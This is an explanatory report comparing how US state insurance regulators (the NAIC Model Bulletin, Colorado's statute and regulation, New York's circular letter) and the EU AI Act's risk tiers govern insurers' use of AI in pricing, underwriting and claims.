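# AI in US Insurance: State Rules Compared with the EU's Cross-Sector AI Act

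## How US insurance is regulated, and what "sectoral" and "horizontal" mean

Insurance companies in the United States use artificial intelligence (AI) to advertise policies, screen applicants, set prices, handle claims and look for fraud. No federal agency supervises most of that work. Each state has an insurance department whose head, usually called the commissioner, applies state insurance law to whatever tools insurers use. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is a single law that covers AI in all industries, including insurance, with stricter duties for riskier uses.

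### State commissioners and the NAIC

New Hampshire created the first insurance commissioner's post in 1850, and by 1871 nearly every state had passed laws specific to insurance, according to the reference entry *McCarran-Ferguson Act* (2017). Today an insurer needs a license from each state where it sells policies, and that state's commissioner can suspend or revoke it. For many products, especially car and home insurance, the insurer must also file its prices, known as rates, with the state. Some states require the commissioner's approval before the insurer charges a new rate, while others let the insurer start charging it and the commissioner object later.

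Policyholders who think an insurer has treated them badly can complain to the department, and a run of similar complaints may bring closer scrutiny. The department also examines insurers directly. Financial examiners check that the company will be able to pay its claims. In a market conduct examination, state inspectors review how the company treats customers by checking its claim files, correspondence and underwriting rules (the rules for accepting or refusing applicants) against the law.

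These rules apply however the insurer reached its decision. If a company charges two drivers of similar risk different prices without a lawful reason, the commissioner can act whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or a neural network set the prices.

Commissioners coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which dates from 1871. It writes model laws, examination handbooks and guidance, collects data, and runs working groups on new problems. It cannot pass a law, license a company or fine one. A model law takes effect in a state only when that state's legislature enacts it, and legislatures often change the text or ignore it. The NAIC has not written a model law on AI. Its main text on the subject is the Model Bulletin of December 2023, which each state may issue as its own guidance. Hilton (2025), in *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer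 conduct exams*, pointed out that the bulletin is neither a model law nor a regulation. States are free to ignore it, as well as the examiners' questionnaire that the NAIC has been drafting. In May 2025 an NAIC working group asked the public whether it should write a model law on AI, Mondaq reported.

The NAIC relies on the states' legal power to make insurers answer its surveys. NAIC staff helped design the 2025 survey of health insurers and analyzed the answers, but sixteen states conducted it under their market conduct authority.

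### The McCarran-Ferguson Act

In 1868 the Supreme Court held that issuing an insurance policy was not interstate commerce, which left insurance regulation to the states. In 1944 the Court held that federal antitrust law applied to an insurance association's business across state lines, which put the states' power to regulate and tax insurers in doubt. Congress responded in 1945 with the McCarran-Ferguson Act.

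Ordinarily a federal statute overrides a state law that conflicts with it. McCarran-Ferguson reverses this for insurance. Under the U.S. Code's *Regulation of Insurance* (2023), an Act of Congress does not displace a state law that regulates insurance "unless such Act specifically relates to the business of insurance". Suppose Congress passed a statute on automated decisions in every industry that never mentioned insurance, and one of its provisions would impair a state's rule on pricing algorithms for car insurers. If the state passed its rule to regulate insurance, the state rule would stand.

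The protection has limits. Congress can remove it with a clause that names insurance. General federal statutes that do not interfere with state law still apply, so insurers must follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on consumer reports, alongside state rules. Federal labor law also applies, and since 2021 most federal antitrust law has applied to health insurance. Outside health insurance, the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices in most industries, applies to insurers only to the extent that state law does not regulate them.

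State insurance commissioners supervise insurers' use of machine learning because of a 1945 federal statute, not because anyone in Washington decided they were best suited to the job. That history is not evidence for or against the arrangement.

### What insurers use AI for

A draft in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), a set of meeting papers from August, lists twelve parts of an insurer's business where examiners may ask about AI. These include marketing, price quotes, claims, customer service, investments and reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy for themselves). The NAIC has asked insurers about their use of AI one line of business at a time. Its latest figures, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), count insurers that use AI, plan to use it or are exploring it.

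| Line of business | Report published | Insurers responding | Use, plan or explore AI | Standard pricing models counted as AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private car | December 2022 | 193 | 88% | No |
| Home | August 2023 | 194 | 70% | No |
| Life | December 2023 | 161 | 58% | Yes |
| Health | May 2025 | 93 | 92% | Yes |

These shares are not directly comparable. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) explains the last column. The car and home surveys left out generalized linear models (GLMs), the standard statistical models of insurance pricing, while the life and health surveys included them. Insurers have used GLMs for decades, so counting them should raise a share, yet life insurers still had the lowest. Regulators also questioned car insurers in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and health insurers over the winter of 2024–25. Michael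 Humphreys, the Pennsylvania commissioner who led the survey work, acknowledged in InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules* that this gap skews the comparison. The 88% for car insurers is best read as an out-of-date minimum.

The headline shares also combine companies that already use AI with companies that are only considering it. The difference is small in health insurance, where 78 of the 93 insurers already used it, and larger in life insurance, where 76 of the 161 (47%) did.

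Insurers use the software for different tasks at each step. In marketing, the most common use is choosing who sees an online advertisement, and 53% of both car and home insurers use, plan to use or are exploring AI there, according to the survey figures compiled in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026). In underwriting, home insurers use it to check that a property matches its description and to process renewals. Life insurers go further, and the NAIC's *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* reports that 29 of the roughly fifty companies that answered that part had software in production that approves or declines applications automatically.

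The use of AI in pricing is more mixed. About 40% of car insurers and 46% of home insurers use, plan to use or are exploring AI to set rates, for instance to score risks or decide how much a rating factor should raise the price. In the NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, 22 insurers reported AI in production for pricing and plan design. But according to Humphreys, none had put an AI model into production to calculate a rating factor, and most of the interest was still at the research stage.

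Car insurers rely on AI most in claims, where 80% use it, plan to use it or are exploring it, compared with 60% of home insurers. Typical systems estimate repair costs from photographs, suggest a settlement or give the human adjuster background information. Fraud detection systems usually flag claims for a person to investigate, though some insurers also use them to find claims that look safe enough to pay quickly. In health insurance, 42 companies had fraud models in production.

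Many health insurers also require prior authorization, meaning that the insurer must agree to a treatment before the patient receives it. Eighteen companies were using AI in production for this. Of the 76 that sell individual policies, 52 used, planned or were exploring AI to help approve requests, and 9 to help deny them. Insurers are evidently more willing to use AI to approve requests than to deny them, though a request that the software does not approve still needs a decision, usually from a human reviewer.

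### Sectoral and horizontal regulation

Sectoral AI regulation applies to one industry, and that industry's existing supervisor enforces it. For example, under Colorado's 2023 insurance regulation, life insurers that use algorithms and outside consumer data must set up controls, find out whether their use leads to unfair discrimination by race, and correct it if so. The state extended the regulation to car and health insurers in October 2025. It does not apply to a Colorado bank or employer that uses a similar algorithm.

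Horizontal regulation means one AI law that applies across industries, usually with duties that grow with risk. The EU AI Act is the leading example, although its duties for insurers do not apply until December 2027. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, a smaller example, took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers companies and public bodies in general. It bans a short list of uses, including manipulating people and intentionally discriminating against a protected group, and the state attorney general enforces it. But Cole and colleagues note that its discrimination clause exempts insurers already subject to insurance statutes on unfair discrimination. Sectoral and horizontal regulation mix in practice, and a general law may leave an industry to its own regulator.

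Supporters of the sectoral approach point to regulators' expertise and existing powers. Insurance departments employ people who can read a rate filing, and they can demand a company's records without waiting for a new statute. The NAIC made this argument in a 2023 dispute with the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office over who should collect data on home insurance, maintaining that state departments had "both the expertise and necessary regulatory authority" (Deloitte, 2023). That claim was about property markets, and it does not show that the same departments have enough people who can analyze a machine-learning model.

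The argument for horizontal rules is that they cover more industries and are more consistent. If each industry writes its own rules, an industry without a strong supervisor may get none, and a company that sells one model to banks, hospitals and insurers faces different requirements from each. Sectoral rules can also leave gaps within a well-supervised industry. For example, many American employers pay for their workers' health care themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan. These self-insured plans fall under federal benefits law, so state AI rules for insurers do not apply to them.

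Consistency is a particular problem for US insurance because its sectoral system consists of more than fifty separate systems. Marc Rowan, chief executive of the investment firm Apollo, warned in September 2026 that states may loosen their rules to attract insurers, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026). The NAIC, answering a senator's questions that same week, said the state system adapts its standards as markets change. Both were talking about insurers' investments and solvency. Rowan's concern applies only partly to AI, because an insurer can move its headquarters to a lenient state but must still obey the market conduct rules of every state where it sells.

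### What would count as evidence

Both cases sound reasonable in theory, so the comparison has to be based on what each system has done. Four kinds of evidence are relevant.

Companies must at least follow the rules already in force. A regulation that binds them today carries more weight than guidance, which carries more weight than a statute whose duties start next year.

Insurers' survey answers are weaker evidence of testing than checkable results from tests run on a model in use. The states that ran the life and health surveys promised not to use the answers to judge whether a company was complying with the law. That probably made companies more candid, but the answers are still the companies' own accounts of themselves.

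The most persuasive evidence of oversight would be problems found and corrected, such as a refund to customers or a model that an insurer withdrew after an examination. In August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the NAIC's working group that a monitoring dashboard that never leads to any change is weak evidence of control, and that a company should be able to show a case in which a person challenged the system's result. It is fair to hold regulators to the same standard, but a clean record is hard to interpret because it can mean that the models are sound or that nobody looked closely.

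The last is the ability to keep up with new kinds of AI. Imsirovic separated predictive AI, which scores or ranks; generative AI, which writes or summarizes; and agentic AI, which carries out a series of steps and can change records or move money. Knowing how to check a pricing model for accuracy teaches a supervisor little about what to do when an agent pays the wrong claim and the error spreads before anyone notices. He described insurers' agentic systems as mostly early pilots in low-stakes jobs, so regulators may still have some time. The August draft of the examiners' questionnaire already has insurers count generative and agentic models separately from GLMs, which the 2021 car survey did not do.

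Even a good record on all four would not show that sectoral regulation is better in general. Insurance had commissioners, licenses, filed rates and a legal concept of unfair discrimination long before it had machine learning. If AI rules work there, that existing system may be the reason, and the same rules could achieve much less in an industry without it. A poor record would be just as hard to interpret, because the cause might be splitting the work among so many states rather than leaving it to insurance regulators. Until the EU's duties for insurers apply, only American regulators will have a record to judge, and it would be a mistake to count the EU's lack of one as a failure.

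Some risks also extend beyond any single industry. Imsirovic warned the commissioners that many insurers may depend on the same vendors, models and cloud providers, so one weakness could affect many companies at once. An insurance commissioner might notice that pattern among insurers. But if the same model also screens tenants and job applicants, the insurance department has no authority to investigate those uses.

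## What state insurance rules require, and where they are in force

Most state insurance departments that have acted on AI have sent insurers a letter explaining how existing insurance law applies to it and what examiners may ask about it. Colorado went further when its legislature passed a statute in 2021 and its Division of Insurance then wrote a regulation that imposes its own duties. New York's 2024 letter is also guidance, but its instructions on testing are much more detailed. Some states have also passed statutes on software that denies health claims, which raise separate questions about human review.

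Under either approach, a commissioner can act if a model treats customers unlawfully. The approaches differ when nothing has visibly gone wrong but the company has no inventory of its models, no test results and nobody in charge of them. Those gaps are a violation in themselves for the insurers that Colorado's regulation covers, while in most other states they only count against a company if an examiner asks about them.

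### The Model Bulletin and the laws behind it

The NAIC (2023) adopted the Model Bulletin on December 4, 2023. It is a form letter from a commissioner to every insurer licensed in the state, with blanks for the department's name and citations to local law. Its stated purpose is to "remind" insurers that decisions affecting consumers must comply with insurance law even when AI made or helped make them.

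The bulletin is based on five NAIC model laws, and each commissioner fills in the state's own versions. The Unfair Trade Practices Act defines and bans unfair and deceptive practices. The Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act sets standards for investigating and settling claims. The Property and Casualty Model Rating Law forbids excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory rates in lines including car and home insurance. The Corporate Governance Annual Disclosure Act requires insurers to report on how their boards and managers run the company. The Market Conduct Surveillance Model Law sets the framework for the department to investigate how insurers treat customers.

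A commissioner who issues the bulletin therefore creates no new offense. If a home insurer's software undervalues roof damage and the company underpays hundreds of customers, the department can pursue the company under the claims settlement law, as it could if human adjusters had made the same mistake. If the software works well but the company never wrote down any controls for it, the commissioner cannot fine the company under the bulletin alone. The company could still be violating the governance disclosure law, because regulators read that law as covering AI oversight, and a report that omits the subject may be incomplete.

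The guidance broadly defines an "AI System" as any machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations, text or other output that influences decisions. This covers chatbots and probably the GLMs that the NAIC's car and home surveys left out. It defines an "Adverse Consumer Outcome" much more narrowly, as a decision that harms a consumer and also violates the standards that the department enforces. A wrongly denied claim therefore counts, but a steep, lawful price increase does not.

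This second definition is hard to apply in practice. The insurer's controls are supposed to reduce the risk of Adverse Consumer Outcomes, so the insurer must first know which outcomes are illegal. That is easy enough when the software misreads a policy's terms, but much harder with unfair discrimination, where regulators and companies disagree about what the law forbids.

### What goes into an AIS Program

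Departments that issue the bulletin expect every licensed insurer to write and maintain an AIS Program. The program should cover systems that make or support regulated decisions at every stage of the business, from product design to fraud detection, and follow each system from design to retirement. Senior managers should run the program and answer for it to the board or a board committee. An insurer may make the program part of its existing risk management and may use an outside framework, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. The program should also include a way to tell affected consumers that the insurer is using AI.

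The insurer's own risk assessment determines how strict its controls should be. The assessment should consider what kind of decision the system affects, how badly a mistake could hurt a customer, how much of the final decision a human makes, how well the company can explain the result, and how much it relies on outside data and models. This approach makes sense for an industry in which some companies use one fraud filter and others run hundreds of models. But a company that underrates a risk will choose weak controls for it, and the bulletin does not require anyone to check the assessment before the system goes into use.

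On governance, the insurer should consider setting out who approves a system, who can overrule whom, what training staff need, and how they report problems to senior managers. The NAIC suggests committees that bring together actuaries, data scientists, lawyers, and claims and underwriting staff. For predictive models, the insurer should also describe how it finds and fixes errors, outliers and unfair discrimination.

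As part of its risk controls, the insurer should have an approval process for building or buying an AI system and should decide where to limit automation. It should know where its data came from, whether they are current, and whether they contain bias. It should keep an inventory of its predictive models with documentation for each, protect customer information and the models from unauthorized access, and retain its records.

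Validation means checking that a system works on cases it has not seen before. The bulletin's examples are comparing a model's accuracy on data held back during development with its accuracy on real cases after launch, and comparing its results with expert judgment. Insurers need to retest because of model drift, the decline in a model's performance as conditions change. For example, a model trained on repair costs from before a jump in car part prices will tend to underestimate later repair claims. They should retest "as necessary", but the NAIC set no schedule or passing score.

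The bulletin's language on bias testing is even weaker. The department "encourages" insurers to develop ways of finding errors, bias and potential unfair discrimination, so a company that ran no test for racial differences could still claim to have followed most of the bulletin.

Under the guidance, an insurer should investigate a vendor before buying its data or model, so that decisions made with the product meet the same legal standards as the insurer's own. Its contracts should include audit rights and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators, but only "where appropriate and available". If a large vendor refuses those terms, the insurer can sign anyway and still follow the guidance.

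### What a regulator may ask to see

The last part of the bulletin lists documents and information that an examiner may request. An insurer can expect these requests whether or not it has a written AIS Program. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024), that state's version of the bulletin, includes the full list.

An examiner can start by asking for the program itself, proof that the insurer adopted it, and an account of any AI systems the program doesn't cover. The insurer may then have to show that it follows the program by providing oversight committee records, its model inventory, records of its data checks, and the results of validation and drift tests. If the examination concerns a particular model, the department can ask where the data came from and what thresholds and similar controls the insurer applied. For a vendor's product,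 it can also ask for the contract, the insurer's investigation of the vendor, and any audits.

Many of these are records that a company has to create before anyone asks for them, which is probably the bulletin's main practical effect. A company that knows a commissioner may demand a model inventory has a reason to keep one, even though no statute requires it. Connecticut's insurance department said its aim was "not to prescribe specific practices", and it allows insurers to show by other means that they comply with the law.

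### Where the bulletin applies

According to a count the NAIC (2026) published in May, 24 states and the District of Columbia had issued the bulletin. Twenty-one of the 25 issued it in 2024, three in early 2025, and Hawaii in December 2025. No state issued it in the first four months of 2026.

Four other states have their own rules or guidance: Colorado has its regulation, New York its circular letter, Texas a 2020 bulletin, and California a 2022 bulletin about allegations of racial bias in the industry. The remaining 22 states, including Florida, are in neither group. None of the four most populous states has therefore adopted the NAIC model bulletin. A national insurer still has to deal with it in states such as Pennsylvania and Illinois, and is unlikely to write an AIS Program for those states alone.

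In spring 2025, Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin* found no sign of significant enforcement in the states that had adopted the bulletin. Most of the states' bulletins were then about a year old, so the finding is weak evidence about what examiners have done since.

The most notable addition is in Connecticut's February 2024 bulletin, which requires insurers based in the state to certify their compliance every year, starting on September 1, 2024. An insurer that complies by a method other than the one in the bulletin must describe that method in its certification. The law firm Day Pitney's *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024) notes that the certification departs from the NAIC's text. It also raises the question of whether the state has softened its position on data, since the new bulletin replaced a 2022 notice on "big data"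 that had its own certification.

Connecticut also tightened some of the wording. The NAIC's text encourages bias testing, but Connecticut wrote that an AIS Program "should specifically address" it. The certification is still the company's own statement about itself, though, and insurers based elsewhere do not have to file one, even if they sell many policies in Connecticut.

### Colorado's statute

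Colorado's rules began with Senate Bill 21-169, *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (Colorado General Assembly, 2021), which passed the Senate 21 to 14 and the House 41 to 23. The governor signed it on July 6, 2021, and it took effect that September. It now appears in the Colorado Revised Statutes as *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021).

The statute bans unfair discrimination based on race, color, religion, disability, sex, gender identity, gender expression, sexual orientation, and national or ethnic origin. The ban applies to every insurance practice, including marketing, underwriting, pricing, claims, the review of medical treatment, and methods of reimbursing providers. The statute also bans unfair discrimination through ECDIS, such as credit scores, purchasing habits, and education or court records, and through the algorithms and predictive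 models that use them.

Under this law, the use of data or a model can be unfairly discriminatory even if the insurer never intended it. To count as unfair discrimination, the use must correlate with a protected trait and produce a disproportionately bad outcome for that group, and the outcome must exceed the "reasonable correlation" with the insurance practice, including losses and costs. For example, if a purchased score raised one racial group's prices by an average of 12% while that group's expected claims were 5% higher, the insurer would have to account for the difference. The legislature set no formula for how much of a gap is reasonable and left the means of testing to the commissioner.

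The commissioner must write separate rules for each type of insurance, after public meetings with companies, agents and consumer representatives, and must consider whether the rules could threaten insurers' solvency. Each set must require insurers to disclose their outside data, explain how they use it, maintain a way of detecting unfair discrimination, and report the results. One or more officers must attest that the company does this continuously.

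The statute also gives insurers a reasonable time to fix a discriminatory model and lets them use data and models that the Division has already assessed and cleared. It does not require them to ask customers about race or any other protected trait. It exempts title insurance, surety bonds and most commercial policies, but not small business policies with annual premiums of $10,000 or less. Insurers do not have to test long-established underwriting and claims practices unless those practices form part of a model that also uses ECDIS.

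### Regulation 10-1-1

The first rule under the statute was Regulation 10-1-1, which has applied to insurers that sell individual life insurance since November 14, 2023. It covers companies that use ECDIS, or algorithms and predictive models that use ECDIS. According to the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025), each of them must:

- write down the principles that guide its use of these data and models, including the aim of preventing unfair discrimination;
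- have the board or a board committee oversee the framework, with senior managers accountable for strategy;
- set up a governance group from departments such as legal, actuarial, data science, underwriting and marketing;
- document its policies for designing, testing, using and monitoring data and models, and train its staff;
- handle complaints in a way that gives customers enough information to act on an adverse decision;
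- rank the risks of its systems, taking into account their effect on consumers;
- keep a current inventory of data sources and models, with version numbers, and explain any material change to it;
- describe its quantitative tests for unfair discrimination, the results, and what it did about them;
- monitor how its models perform, including drift;
- document how it selects vendors;
- review the whole framework every year.

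Much of this list could have come from an AIS Program, but here the insurer must do these things. If it does not, the Division can impose civil penalties, order it to stop a practice, or suspend or revoke its license. The insurer remains responsible when a vendor supplied the data or the model, though the vendor may send documents directly to the Division.

The regulation is narrower than the Model Bulletin in two ways. An insurer that uses no ECDIS is exempt from the whole framework, however complex its models are. Insurers covered by the framework have to look for unfair discrimination only by race, although the statute lists eight other traits.

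The testing requirement is also incomplete. Insurers must describe and act on tests "pursuant to requirements established by the Division", but the Division's rule on those tests is still a draft. Until the Division adopts a rule, a company can have the board committee, inventory and policies in place but no official way to measure whether its models discriminate.

Each insurer using ECDIS must file an annual compliance report of no more than ten pages. The report lists the job title and qualifications of the person responsible for each requirement, and an officer signs it to attest that the insurer complies. If no officer can attest to this, the insurer must submit a plan for correcting the problem. Insurers that do not use ECDIS must have an officer attest to that every year, and those that plan to start must file a report first.

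The attestation makes it harder for a company to claim later that nobody was in charge. But it is not an independent check, and the public cannot read it. The statute treats what insurers submit as trade secrets that cannot be obtained through open-records requests or private lawsuits, although the commissioner can publish combined or anonymized data. The 2021 act also required the Division to report to legislators each year, until July 1, 2025, on any changes in insurance rates that resulted from the law.

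### The extension to car and health insurance

Colorado's regulation applied only to life insurers for nearly two years. The first draft of a wider version dates to December 6, 2024 (Debevoise, *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers*, 2025). The Colorado Division of Insurance opened the formal rulemaking on April 22, 2025 (Faegre Drinker, *Colorado Division of Insurance Takes Next Steps to Expand AI-Related Governance*, 2025). It adopted the amendment, which extended the regulation to health and auto insurers, on August 20 (InsureReinsure, *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation*, 2025).

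The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Notice of Adoption* (2025) confirms that the amended regulation took effect on October 15, 2025, and covers private passenger car insurance and health benefit plans as well as individual life insurance. The reporting dates differ by type of insurance.

| Duty for insurers already using ECDIS | Life | Car and health |
|---|---|---|
| Progress report | June 1, 2024 | December 1, 2025 |
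| First annual compliance report, with officer attestation | December 1, 2024 | July 1, 2026 |
| Framework documents available on request | From December 1, 2024 | From July 1, 2026 |

The Division adjusted the definition of ECDIS for the new lines. For car insurers it includes telematics, the data that a phone or in-car device records about a person's driving, while for health insurers it excludes the patient's medical records. For health insurers only, when these data or models inform a decision to refuse or change a request for treatment, a health care provider acting for the insurer must be ultimately responsible for that decision.

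Car and health insurers had eight and a half months between the effective date and their first attestation. Since July 2026, three large lines of insurance in Colorado have been under binding rules on how insurers govern outside data and models. The statute also covers home insurance, but the regulation does not.

### New York's circular letter

New York's Department of Financial Services adopted Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 on July 11, 2024. Debevoise's *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data* (2024) explains that the department uses circular letters to interpret existing law and indicate its enforcement priorities, and that courts have historically given those interpretations some deference. The letter's legal status is thus close to that of a Model Bulletin in another state, but Locke Lord's *New York DFS Issues Circular Letter No. 7* (2024) noted that the department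 did not follow the NAIC's version of the text.

The letter builds on a 2019 letter about outside data in life insurance underwriting. It covers all types of insurance, but only underwriting and pricing. It applies to AI systems whether or not they use ECDIS. The department's definition of ECDIS excludes motor vehicle reports, prescription drug data, criminal history searches and one insurance industry data exchange.

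The letter focuses on testing. The insurer first checks whether its data or model has disproportionate adverse effects on a protected class, or treats similar customers differently. If it finds neither, it can stop. Otherwise, it must look for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation, and change the system if there is none. If there is one, the insurer must still search for another variable or method that would meet its business needs with less discrimination. If it finds one, it should switch and test again. If not, it can keep the system but must repeat the search at least once a year.

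The department expects tests before a system goes into use, every year after that, and after any material change. The NAIC's bulletin sets no schedule for bias tests.

Debevoise's lawyers pointed out that the department says insurers may fit their approach to the risk, but its testing instructions seem to leave no room for skipping detailed tests on a low-risk system. They also noted that the department does not expect insurers to collect new data about customers' protected traits. Companies can estimate race, and perhaps sex, from a name and address, so the lawyers concluded that testing will in practice probably be limited to those traits. The relevant New York law also protects people by religion, disability and marital status, which are much harder to infer.

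New York also went further on notice to consumers. An insurer should tell consumers whether it uses AI in underwriting or pricing and whether it gets data about them from outside vendors. Consumers can then ask which data led to the decision. This addresses a complaint consumer advocates have made about the NAIC's approach.

The three texts cover different systems. Software that estimates the cost of a car repair from a photograph falls under the Model Bulletin, which covers claims handling, but not under New York's letter. It falls under Colorado's regulation only if it uses outside consumer data. A neural network that prices car insurance from the driver's past claims and the type of car would be subject to the bulletin and New York's letter, but it would probably be exempt in Colorado. No state is strictest on every point, so a national car insurer cannot comply everywhere by following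 one state's rules.

### What may change next

California may be next to add rules. Its insurance department is asking insurers how they use and govern AI, what role vendors play, and how AI affects their operations, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). Answers are due on December 30, 2026. A virtual workshop on December 15, open to consumers and researchers as well as companies, will cover topics including fairness, privacy, human oversight, and insurers' responsibility for vendors' technology. The department will use the results to decide whether it needs more safeguards or guidance, so new requirements are unlikely before 2027. Connecticut is further along. In December 2026, it proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims and ways to halt unauthorized AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes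 ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*).

Minutes in the NAIC's *2025 Fall National Meeting* (2025) record a disagreement over whether the NAIC should write a model law. Peter Kochenburger, a law professor who represents consumers at the NAIC, worried that waiting would delay specific rights, above all the right to review and correct the information an insurer used. David Snyder of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association replied that the industry was united in seeing no need for a model law and preferred further guidance. Humphreys, the working group's chair, said regulators had made no decision. He wanted to poll members about disclosure and transparency, and thought the trial of the examiners' questionnaire, now the Supplement, could reveal gaps in the rules.

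Kochenburger's argument has a sound legal basis. A bulletin can explain duties that insurers already have, but it cannot give a customer a right that no statute contains. A department expects an insurer's AIS Program to include notice to consumers, but a customer who never receives that notice cannot sue over the bulletin. The industry's argument is stronger for conduct that the law already forbids, such as unfair claims handling, because a model law would mostly repeat that law.

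The NAIC recently dropped its plan for a new model law on consumer privacy and went back to revising an older regulation, according to Carlton Fields' *Around the Track NAIC Technology Regulation Work So Far in 2026* (2026). This suggests that regulators find it easier to update existing texts, though it does not settle what will happen to an AI law.

The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an organization of state lawmakers, has proposed its own AI model act, and the NAIC's working group heard an update on it in September 2025. NCOIL's members sit in the legislatures that would have to enact either organization's text, which gives them an advantage over the NAIC's commissioners. If both groups finish a model, states could end up choosing between them.

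The Model Bulletin remains the reference text. The NAIC's May 2026 list still links to the December 2023 version, and regulators took several of the Supplement's definitions from the bulletin. The NAIC has focused on the Supplement instead, and has widened the trial to cover machine learning, as Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported.

The main instruments stood as follows in December 2026.

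| Instrument | Legal force | Insurance covered | Testing for discrimination | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC Model Bulletin (2023) | None until a state issues it, then guidance under existing law | All lines and all stages of the business | Encouraged | In 24 states and D.C. as of May 1, 2026 |
| Connecticut's bulletin (2024) | Guidance, with a yearly certification for insurers based in the state | All lines and all stages | The AIS Program should address it | In effect; ongoing testing proposed in December 2026 |
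| Colorado SB21-169 (2021) | Statute | Most personal lines and some small business policies | The commissioner must write testing rules for each line | In force since September 2021 |
| Colorado Regulation 10-1-1 (2023, amended 2025) | Binding regulation | Individual life, private car and health plans that use ECDIS | Required, but the rule that sets the tests is a draft | In force for life since November 14, 2023, and for car and health since October 15, 2025 |
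| New York Circular Letter No. 7 (2024) | Guidance under existing law | All lines, underwriting and pricing only | Expected before use, yearly, and after material changes | In effect since July 11, 2024 |
| California AI survey (2026) | None; it gathers information | Insurers' use of AI in general | No | Answers due December 30, 2026 |

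## How the EU's risk tiers apply to insurance

State insurance rules apply to a company because it is licensed to sell insurance. Under the EU AI Act, a company's duties depend on the purpose of each AI system it builds or uses, so an insurer can have many duties for one model and almost none for another.

### The four tiers

The top tier consists of banned practices. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists nine, including social scoring and harmful manipulation. Few of them concern insurers, but Debevoise's *Europe's Regulatory Approach to AI in the Insurance Industry* (2025) points out that the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace might. An insurer may not use software that grades its call center staff on how calm and friendly their voices sound.

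High-risk systems, the next tier, are legal, but the companies that build and use them must meet the Act's full set of duties. Annex III lists the high-risk uses in eight areas, such as employment, education and policing. The Debevoise lawyers found three entries that could affect insurers: risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, credit scoring, and the kinds of emotion recognition that the Act does not ban.

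In the third tier, companies mainly have to disclose their use of AI, for example by making clear that a chatbot is a machine. Everything else falls into the fourth tier, where the Act requires almost nothing beyond a general duty to help staff understand AI. Separate rules apply to developers of general-purpose models.

### The one insurance entry

Point 5(c) of Annex III covers systems for "risk assessment and pricing in relation to natural persons" (people, as opposed to companies) in life and health insurance. Lawmakers chose these two types of insurance because a refusal or a high price can seriously damage someone's livelihood, and a badly designed model can discriminate.

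The Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk list in May 2026. EU AI Regulation Decoded, a newsletter on the Act, reported that the consultation would run until July 23 and the final version was due by the end of the year. The final guidelines will not bind courts, but national authorities will probably follow them.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the entry for life and health insurance broadly. The legal text says risk assessment "and" pricing, but under the draft either one is enough to make a system high-risk. A system that only decides whether to accept an applicant is high-risk even if another program sets the price. So is one that changes a customer's exclusions or deductible. The draft also covers accident and sickness insurance, long-term care insurance, and credit life insurance,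 which pays off a loan if the borrower dies.

It also includes personal pensions, insofar as they can significantly affect someone's livelihood in old age. PensionsEurope (2026), which represents pension funds, asked the Commission to delete that reference, arguing that point 5(c) does not mention pensions and that guidelines should not add to the law. The objection is fair, because Annex III is a closed list that the Commission can change only through a formal procedure, under set conditions.

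In one of its examples, the Commission treats as high-risk a system that predicts the yearly medical costs of a risk group and uses the result to set each member's premium. But Burning Cost (2026), an insurance pricing blog, reads "natural persons" to mean that the entry covers pricing of individuals, not of a portfolio. Whether a health insurer's group rates are high-risk may depend on which reading the Commission adopts in the final text.

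Other insurance is outside the entry. The Commission names car and home insurance as examples, so a car insurer can price with a neural network without taking on any of the high-risk duties. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *EC Consultation on High Risk AI Systems* (2025) shows that actuaries had asked for explicit coverage of compulsory car liability insurance.

Claims handling is also outside the high-risk tier, even in health insurance. The Commission reasons that a claims system checks whether a claim is valid under the policy or how much to pay, rather than assessing a person's risk. It concedes that the result might affect a customer's enjoyment of the insurance. Another entry in Annex III covers public benefits, including healthcare. On its AI Act information site, the Commission gives the example of software that screens applications for healthcare and picks out those that need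 an in-depth examination. That software is high-risk even when a human case handler decides whether to send the application on. Excluding insurance claims follows the wording of the law, but it has the odd result that a private health insurer could use much the same software on its claims without any of the high-risk duties.

A separate fraud detection system is not high-risk under the AI Act, but if fraud detection is only a feature of a life insurance pricing model, the whole model remains high-risk.

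### Exceptions, and why profiling rules them out

Article 6(3) lets a provider, the party that develops a system, take it out of the high-risk tier if the system does only a minor job of one of four kinds. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, such as turning scanned application forms into text. It may improve work a human has already finished, such as the wording of a letter. It may detect departures from earlier decision patterns so that a person can review them. Or it may prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing an applicant's file.

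The provider decides for itself whether an exception applies. It must write down its reasons before it sells or uses the system, and register the system in an EU database. Under the Commission's draft, adding a human reviewer is not enough to qualify for an exception, because a system that gives a recommendation on a particular case plays a decisive role even if a person signs the decision.

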